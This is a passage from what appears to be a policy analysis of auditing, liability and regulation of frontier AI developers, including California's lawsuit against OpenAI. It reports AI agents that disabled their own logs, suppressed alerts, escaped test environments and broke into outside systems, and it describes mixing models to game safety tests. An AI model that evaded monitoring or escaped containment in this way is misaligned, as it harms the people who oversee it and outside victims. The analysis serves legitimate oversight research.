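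| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits above $500 million in revenue | Yes, yearly | The developer, then the public and the state in redacted form | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Yes, yearly; the largest also need a licensed verifier | The verifier's report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Proposed |
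| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Outside evaluation for those who sign the code's safety chapter, with exceptions | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

### One finding, three routes

In the earlier hypothetical, an agent could switch off its own log, although the developer had claimed in its safety case that it could not. Suppose the developer also promised in its framework that staff would never use an agent that can disable its monitoring, and staff are using this one every day.

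#### Illinois

The auditor might miss the flaw, because the law requires a compliance check and does not clearly entitle the auditor to run new tests on the model. If the framework had not mentioned monitoring, the flaw might not count as a violation even if the auditor found it.

Here the framework does mention it, so the auditor should report a deviation. The auditor could still decide that the developer had "substantially complied" overall. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and could redact the details of the test on cybersecurity grounds. The attorney general would receive the redacted version and could sue, ignore it or ask for more information. Even a successful suit might end with a $1 million fine and the agent still in use.

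The developer also has the easier option of changing its framework to allow agents that disable their logs "in rare cases", as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The old violation would remain, but the next audit would apply the new rule. The public might notice the change, and the developer would have to defend it.

#### The accord

The accord's audit is better suited to this flaw than the Illinois audit. The outside auditor is supposed to check whether the company's monitoring works as intended, regardless of what its framework promises. The auditor reports the failed log to the board committee, which should make managers fix it.

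If the committee accepts the managers' view that ten failures in 400 don't matter, the company may take no further action. The government and the public may never hear of the finding, partly because the auditor may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A leak or a shareholder lawsuit could make it public. Whether or not the accord is binding, the company would take a legal risk if it publicly claimed that its monitoring worked, because federal and state laws forbid companies to deceive consumers.

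#### The European Union

The EU AI Act may not apply after a bad finding, because it generally covers a model only once a company puts it on the European market. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that only the developer's own staff in California use.

If the developer also sells the model in Europe and has signed the code, the AI Office should receive the outside evaluators' report. Officials would usually talk to the company first. They could also repeat the test, ask for a log the agent can't access and threaten to restrict sales until the developer supplies one. If the company offered a credible fix, the Commission could make the offer binding and close the case. That would be a good result if someone later checked the fix.

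The Commission might also give priority to other cases, or the company might challenge a fine in court. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and a court annulled the fine in 2022. A restriction on sales could have an effect much sooner, because an appeal does not automatically suspend it.

### Who checks the auditors

Illinois has no licensing board for AI auditors, so in practice the developer decides who is qualified. The attorney general could later argue that the audit was too poor to count, but only after an official became suspicious and looked into it.

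Auditors on California's register must list their qualifications and methods, report important changes within 90 days, and show their registration number in advertisements. The state can investigate alleged violations and refer them to the attorney general. Registration mostly establishes who an auditor is and what it claims to do. The voluntary credential for Independent Verification Organizations is closer to accreditation, because applicants must show that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable tests. The state is due to publish its criteria by May 2027, along with procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its status.

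The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers of the largest developers to hold a licence. An applicant would submit its testing methods for approval and show that it is independent of the industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though the department may not discover a bad approval until after an accident.

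The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing its licence would be the main penalty a careless verifier faced. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, though, few organisations might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

#### An inspector of auditors

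A stronger model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its members. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select individual audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem. It can also fine auditors and bar them from auditing public companies.

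Inspectors in an AI version could read the transcripts of the invented agent's 400 trials, rerun some of them, and ask why the auditor had accepted the company's explanation for two of the failures. An auditor who knew this might happen would have less reason to be lenient. The Gujarat back-checks worked similarly.

The AI body would have far fewer audits to inspect than the PCAOB, so it could review every one. But it would first have to write standards like those accountants already have. It would also need experts who could judge the tests and whom developers would trust with their secrets, and they would probably come from the small group that already does the auditing. If developers still chose and paid their auditors, inspections alone might not be enough, as the deficient audits found by the PCAOB suggest.

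### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office had sent the company an investigative subpoena in October, and his two claims rest on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so he did not need an audit or a new AI law.

In the first claim, Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The company promised strict controls and constant oversight, but he alleges that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Los Angeles Times'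 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

California's complaint discusses OpenAI's own disclosures at length. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These were not 80 attacks on other companies. Attorney General Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

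OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a spokesman pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic has reported four similar cases, in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission during tests, according to Mascellino. These cases may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they do not address the claim that the company misled people about those precautions.

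#### What a court could do

Bonta wants the judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A judge could impose detailed conditions on testing, such as isolation from the internet or an outside monitor, and punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. The suit could therefore lead to stronger remedies than any American AI law now in force provides. It also lets the state demand documents and question employees under oath, which no voluntary evaluator can do.

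The state is also asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants by counting individual marketing communications. OpenAI's total could similarly depend on how many misleading statements the state proves and how many people saw them.

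The outcome of public nuisance claims is harder to predict. Local governments in California brought them against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000. They won $1.15 billion at trial, an appeals court narrowed the award, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The companies had stopped selling lead paint for homes decades earlier, so the delay did not let them sell more of it. OpenAI, however, may release several generations of models before a final judgment, unless the judge orders changes while the case is under way.

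## Why a developer that depends on deployment may resist

While California's case against OpenAI goes on, the company can keep selling its models and training new ones, and those sales may be worth far more to it than any penalty. A developer in that position has a financial reason to resist oversight even if its managers take the dangers of AI seriously. Its revenue, market value and influence depend on deploying models early and widely, and outside control can delay or narrow deployment. The developer pays for a delay, but much of the risk that the delay would reduce falls on other people. This suggests that the developer will prefer less control than the public would choose, though each step in the argument is open to objection.

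### What an early release is worth

A developer that held a model back for four months could lose most of its advantage over cheaper products. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and cost it revenue.

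Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices than a trailing one. If he is right, even a manager who cared only about safety would have a reason to release early.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on November 30, the day it announced that it had put off training its next model, but this is weak evidence of how investors would react if an overseer held up a product that was ready to sell. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The delay also left Anthropic with new models to sell, which it had released in September and early November.

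### What outside control can delay

Most American oversight does not affect release dates. A yearly compliance review in Illinois happens whether or not a new model is waiting for release, and a good report might even speed up sales to cautious customers. A developer has little to fear from a review that cannot stop releases or sales. It has much more to fear from the European Commission's power to restrict sales, or from the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, so it is likely to resist those powers harder.

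Checks with no legal force can also take time, as OpenAI's staff apparently found before the July 2026 incident. Two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report of September 29, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

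The account relies on unnamed employees, though the newspaper's reporters saw messages from the exchange. OpenAI replied that it took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. But its own inquiry supported the employees' concerns. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. Nobody has shown that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack, but their account does describe managers choosing a release date over a safeguard. An outside adviser with no power to delay the release would probably have had no more success than they did.

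Haste does not explain everything in the report. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Fixing the flaw would hardly have delayed a model's release, so his first reaction looks more like wounded pride than commercial calculation.

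OpenAI behaved differently once it came under public scrutiny. By late September it had paused training of its most advanced models and declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. This is some evidence that OpenAI responds to incentives, because a second escape would by then have harmed it far more than the first. It could also mean that the company had learned from its mistake.

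### Who pays for a delay and who bears the risk

Suppose that waiting a month to test a new model would cost its developer $330 million in sales and its customers $500 million in lost use, but would lower the chance of a $300 billion accident by half a percentage point. A developer has itself suggested a loss of this size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

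On average the wait prevents $1.5 billion of damage and costs $830 million, so the public should want it. If the developer expected to pay for a tenth of the damage, it would save only $150 million on average by waiting, less than half of what it would lose in sales, so it would release the model at once.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports. They would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but a founder stands to gain more from AI than a stranger does, and so has more reason to accept the risk. Many staff also think that the danger would remain if they stopped. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that colleagues feel "trapped in a race", according to Associated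 Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). They can stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or carry on and perhaps take part in enormous harm. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, blamed the race for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people, Duball reports.

### Less control than the public would choose

The public may not choose well either. People blame an official for an accident that a stricter rule would have prevented, but seldom for a medicine that arrived a year late, so a regulator may demand too much delay. In the example above, a three-month wait with no further gain in safety would cost $2.49 billion to prevent $1.5 billion of damage, and the company would be right to object. The argument shows the direction of the company's bias, but it doesn't show that officials are unbiased.

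Resistance here means conduct that reduces what an overseer can learn, judge or enforce. A company can prefer less control without resisting, just as most people would like to pay less tax but still file an honest return. Whether a company resists depends on what it stands to gain, how likely it is to get caught and the consequences if it is.

### The inspection game

Economists' standard model for this decision is the inspection game, which builds on a 1968 paper by Gary Becker that treated crime as a calculation of expected gain and loss. The first half of the game is Feaver's comparison for soldiers, applied to a company.

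A firm gains *g* by skipping a safeguard, such as two weeks of monitoring before a release. The overseer audits the firm with probability *a*, and an audit uncovers the violation with probability *d*, in which case the firm pays a penalty *F*. The firm complies when the expected penalty, *a* × *d* × *F*, is at least *g*, so the lowest audit rate that ensures compliance is *g* / (*d* × *F*).

The overseer also has costs. Let *k* be the cost of an audit and *B* the value to the overseer of catching a violation, in harm prevented or in credit for the agency. If firms violate the rule with probability *v*, an audit has an expected benefit of *v* × *d* × *B*, and the overseer audits if that exceeds *k*.

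Suppose that a certain audit would deter the firm and that a certain violation would justify an audit. If every firm complied, audits would find nothing, and the overseer would save money by stopping them. Once the audits stopped, firms would skip the safeguard. Audits would then pay again, the overseer would bring them back, and firms would return to compliance. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour only when both are indifferent between their two options. For the firm, this happens when

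*a* = *g* / (*d* × *F*),

and for the overseer when

*v* = *k* / (*d* × *B*).

The penalty *F* appears only in the first equation. A higher penalty lets the overseer deter firms with fewer audits, so it audits less until skipping the safeguard is as tempting as before, and the violation rate does not change.

In one example, a developer gains $33 million from a violation and faces a $330 million penalty if an audit finds it. An audit has an even chance of doing so. Each audit costs the overseer $1 million, and catching a violation is worth $20 million to it.

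| Case | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% |
| The penalty doubles to $660 million | 10% | 10% |
| An audit costs half as much | 20% | 5% |
| A catch is worth twice as much to the overseer | 20% | 5% |
| Audits find 80% of violations | 12.5% | 6.25% |

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for a pair of AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to check the answers. The first model's honesty depends only on the second one's rewards and costs. They also find that the two models do not naturally settle at the balance point. Among regulators, the equivalent would be years of neglect followed by a crackdown. Their experiments concern software, so they support the logic of the game but provide little evidence of how often real agencies behave this way.

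The result also assumes that the overseer can choose how often to audit. Illinois law sets the rate at once a year, so a higher fine there would not reduce the number of audits. But the attorney general still decides which reports to pursue, and could lose interest after several quiet years. The result would also change if the overseer kept the fines it collected. A larger fine would then make catching each violation worth more to the overseer, and violations would fall.

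### A fine against a month's revenue

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $3.3 billion a month. Suppose skipping a safeguard brought sales forward and added 1% to one month's revenue, about $33 million. The highest penalty in Illinois is $3 million, for a repeat violation. That penalty cannot deter the company at any audit rate, because OpenAI would still gain $30 million even if every audit took place and found everything. If the overall chance of getting caught (*a* × *d*) were one in ten, the penalty would have to be about $330 million to offset the gain.

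The $33 million is revenue, and OpenAI's profit would be smaller after computing costs. A court might also count repeated violations separately. At $1 million for the first and $3 million for each one after it, 12 violations would cost $34 million, so the expected fines would exceed the revenue if the company were certain to be caught. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it would take 111 violations.

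Lawsuits could cost more than the fine. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law, in addition to the attorney general's suit. Lost customers could cost even more. If exposure drove away 1% of a year's sales at the current pace, OpenAI would lose about $400 million. A one-in-ten chance of that would be an expected loss of $40 million, more than the gain from skipping the safeguard. For a company this size, customers' reaction may deter violations more than the statute, if customers hear about them. A developer that can redact an embarrassing audit report weakens both deterrents.

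A firm may also be able to lower its chance of failing an audit without improving its models. Suppose a rule allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 6% of test questions on biology and 6% on hacking. One model gives harmful answers to 10% of the biology questions and none of the hacking questions, and another does the reverse. Each model fails alone, but a firm that sends each question to one of the two at random will average 5% in each subject and pass.

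Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove a general version of this. Licences based only on test results can make the market unprofitable for every violator and profitable for every compliant firm only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. Checklists of separate requirements often break this condition, and the regulator must then let some violators through or shut out some compliant firms.

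### Why no firm wants to slow down alone

The calculation so far has involved one company and its overseer. Competition changes it, because a developer's loss from slowing down depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers would each be better off if both slowed down. The table shows what one of them gains in each case.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 10 | 0 |
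| Developer races | 8 | 5 |

If the rival slows down, the developer should do the same, since 10 is better than 8. If the rival races, it should race too. Slowing down is the better bet only if the chance *p* that the rival will also slow down satisfies

10*p* > 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above five in seven, or about 71%. Two companies that both want a slower pace will therefore race if each is only 60% sure of the other. If racing alone paid 12 instead of 8, they would race even if each trusted the other completely.

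A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, models this type of race. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes one outcome in which both sides race regardless, and another in which both would rather pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. Increasing the winner's advantage does the most to shrink the range of cases in which an agreement makes sense.

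#### The September call

Amodei's September essay seems to describe the second outcome. He wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". His plan called for embedded evaluators, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement with authoritarian governments. The companies would need government help, possibly including a waiver of the antitrust laws that stop competitors from making such deals. He thought a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

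Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace. But on its own, Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators watch it, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes. Slowing down depended on others. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

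Critics are more skeptical of the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a contest for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that contest when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Tech Trenches had dismissed an earlier pledge by the company, which applied only if every rival made the same one, as a promise it would never have to keep. A sincere executive who feared being exploited by rivals and a cynical one who wanted good publicity would both have offered to slow down if others did, and would act differently only when offered a binding rule.

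The November announcement, which did not depend on any rival acting first, is the best evidence against the claim that no firm slows down alone. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, and it reassigned more than 100 employees to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

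The six-week delay is short, though, and no outsider can check it, because only Anthropic knew the original date. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei still thinks only a law can ensure that companies comply widely. A leading company can evidently accept a delay of this length, but it would find six months much harder with competitors about four months behind.

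The race also gives developers a reason to want some oversight. In the two-company example, each has to be 71% sure that the other has slowed down, and an evaluator inside both companies could give them that confidence. Amodei likewise calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace. A developer could oppose a check that applied only to itself and support the same check on everyone without contradicting itself.

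#### Competition among auditors

The people who do the checking can also become less vigilant. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategy. The regulators decide whether to invest in better ways of detecting unsafe conduct, and AI companies decide whether to take care.

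If the government pays regulators only for the violations they catch, the market tends to fall into a cycle. When regulators are vigilant, companies learn to take care and there is little to catch. Vigilance then stops earning regulators money, so they give it up, and companies can cut corners again. The inspection game has the same cycle, but with an agency's budget instead of an auditor's income. The model shows how easily a well-meant bounty can fail, but its numbers are assumptions, and no such market yet exists for AI.

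### Reasons to accept oversight

#### Customers and recruits

Amodei thinks the market can also reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the press.

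The mechanism is plausible because a few thousand researchers have enormous bargaining power, but the account comes from the head of the company that benefits. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice because they think it is the right answer, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much such practices matter. Customers and recruits can also respond only to what they see, so they might reward a company for publishing a long risk report without being able to tell whether the tests in it were any good.

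#### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has more reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay for a tenth of the damage and refused to wait. It would have waited if its share had been above 22%, because waiting would then have saved it more than $330 million on average. Insurance could have a similar effect if premiums rose with risk, but insurers are still reluctant to cover AI.

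Developers take liability seriously. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that its models' growing autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability and would make companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks this is enough without regulation. Many victims would fail to prove carelessness, so the developer's expected share could easily stay below 22%.

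Liability can also make a developer less willing to be audited. An audit report that describes a fault is evidence that the company knew about it, and a plaintiff may be able to obtain the report. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning a thorough audit.

#### Rules that hurt rivals more

After Amodei's September essay, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had given one answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit because it can keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this argument to AI and predicts that costly rules will stifle new companies while established ones can easily afford them.

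Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers called for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. She told Tom's Hardware that the developers were worried about both safety and their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of the developers' fears are genuine, but he does not want governments to let them form a "safety cartel".

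The cost of an audit is weak evidence for a cartel. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million. That is 0.2% of sales for a developer with $500 million in revenue and about 0.0015% for Anthropic, and neither amount would put a company out of business. Illinois does not require audits of companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the newest firms would pay nothing. Amodei's proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, which would give smaller rivals outside the law time to catch up.

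Rules that only some developers can obey would do more to protect incumbents. The kill-switch requirement California is considering could be one of these rules. Anthropic could probably comply because it runs Claude on computers that it or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes its weights could not comply, because it has no way to recall the copies others have downloaded. A strict version of the rule would make open-weight release illegal, and Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors.

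## How developers have resisted and cooperated so far

A developer might back a strict kill-switch rule because it fears losing control of its models, or because the rule would rid it of cheap open-weight competitors. Outsiders can rarely tell which, but they can see what developers have done and ask whether it weakened or helped oversight.

### A test for resistance

If resistance means any conduct that reduces what an overseer can learn, judge or enforce, it includes successfully appealing an unjust fine. The test should therefore also depend on whether the company offers reasons that a neutral party can examine and reject. A company that takes its objection to court and obeys the ruling is using the system, while one that decides for itself whether its objection is valid is resisting.

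Suppose a regulator assigns a developer an accounting firm that employs nobody able to test a model. The developer can object, name the missing skill and let the regulator find a replacement. It would be resisting if it simply refused entry, or if it objected to one firm after another until none of the few qualified organisations remained. The EU code's exemption for developers that can find nobody qualified raises the same problem. Unless someone at the AI Office checks that they looked, any developer could claim it.

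Complaints about duplicate audits are easier to settle, since anyone can compare the two sets of requirements. In an August 2025 letter quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI (2025) advised California to avoid rules that repeated those of other democratic governments. It asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU option had some merit, because the code requires safety reports and outside evaluation. The federal option had less, because such agreements concern testing and would not replace incident reports or whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 is narrower and lets the state accept a federal rule in place of its own incident reporting only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

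Open lobbying for a weaker bill also passes this test. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that would have let the state act against careless developers before any harm occurred. The company asked them to drop most of that early enforcement, along with a proposed new agency. Legislators accepted much of this, and Anthropic then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The letter reduced what a future overseer could enforce, but legislators and the bill's supporters could read its arguments and answer them. Opponents have no arguments to answer when a company lobbies privately or spends money to end a legislator's career. Both are lawful, and both count as resistance under this test when they aim at weaker oversight.

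The last case is support for a law that burdens rivals more. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity, to SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Still, the proposal would let an overseer learn more, so it is not resistance, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain. Legislators can deal with the burden on rivals by exempting small companies, as SB 53 already does for its heavier duties.

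### Keeping information from an overseer

#### Refusal

In the best-documented refusal, Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters. The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no large Chinese developer.

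Meta openly refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which the law allowed. The AI Act binds the company either way, and European courts can decide whether the Commission asks too much of it. But the refusal makes the AI Office's work harder, because officials may have to request from Meta, piece by piece, the information that signatories submit unprompted. xAI's partial signature matters less for safety, since the company accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk.

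#### Delay

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In 2023, it had promised the White House to publish such reports for significant new models. Google said the release was experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a similar promise it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

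The delay lasted only three weeks, but people were using the model throughout. A neutral party could have ruled on Google's reason for it, but nobody had the authority to decide whether an "experimental" release open to the public counted, so Google's reading prevailed.

#### Narrowing of scope

An overseer can have full access and still learn little if the law confines it to minor questions. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in July 2026 for a limit of this kind on the states. He wrote that they should not "conduct highly technical reviews" because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems.

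He was probably right about the expertise, since no state has anything like the federal testing centre. But federal testing was voluntary. If the states had followed his advice and Congress had done nothing, no American official would have had a legal duty to judge whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI softened its position in September, when it endorsed California's SB 813 and its system for approving independent assessors. The company still preferred federal assessments but accepted that a state could start.

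### Weakening the standard

#### Compliance in form only

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of how companies treat their promises. It covers the eight commitments that 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. It splits them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats.

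The researchers collected what each of the 16 companies had published about its own conduct up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each of the 30 indicators that its documents showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest and published a justification for every score.

| Company | Score |
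|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Apple | 13.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |

The scores for individual items are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market them. None showed that it supported efforts to educate the public about the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that let the federal testing centre examine their models. Eight companies earned no point for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

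Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits their company scores, since eleven companies scored zero, three scored two points out of three, and the other two can have scored at most one each.

Information sharing is the clearest case of companies complying in form only. Every company earned the point for joining a forum because all belonged to a government-run consortium, but only seven earned the point for a forum that actually shared information about risks. Many also scored full marks on labelling AI-made sound and images because they built no models that produced any.

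The study cannot show how many promises the companies broke. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any. Some had good reason not to, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers accepted companies' own documents as evidence without inspecting anything. The study also does not compare the companies' conduct with what they would have done without the commitments. The first companies to sign averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the second group, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments.

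#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once made an unusually strict promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, this could mean having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

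On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. These reasons match the two-company race described earlier. They also imply that a company keeps a promise to itself only while the commercial cost is acceptable.

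In return, Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offered more disclosure through regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. The arrangement produced results quickly when METR reviewed the February report and found that Anthropic had not supported its claim about automated research. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the company, but neither California nor Illinois can hold it to a promise that it has deleted from its published framework. By July the company had revised the policy four more times.

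Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic announced the policy change openly and explained it, but no neutral party could rule on the explanation, because the company both made the promise and decided whether to keep it. In November it delayed training its next model without being obliged to, so it is still willing to slow down when it chooses.

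#### The November statement and the question of capture

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement said that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It also accused the company of weakening its own pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". At least 80 prominent people had signed when the statement appeared, and more than 1,000 within a week.

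The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and both supporters and opponents of faster AI development. Some had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, among them Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of its rival xAI. The first two charges rest on Anthropic's own publications, including a prospectus that presents Claude's role in building the next Claude as a competitive advantage. The third is harder to check. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the organisers' claim that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The 2024 California letter supports their claim about SB 1047, a bill the Center's own political arm had co-sponsored. But the letter was public, and Anthropic endorsed the state's next safety bill, SB 53, before it passed.

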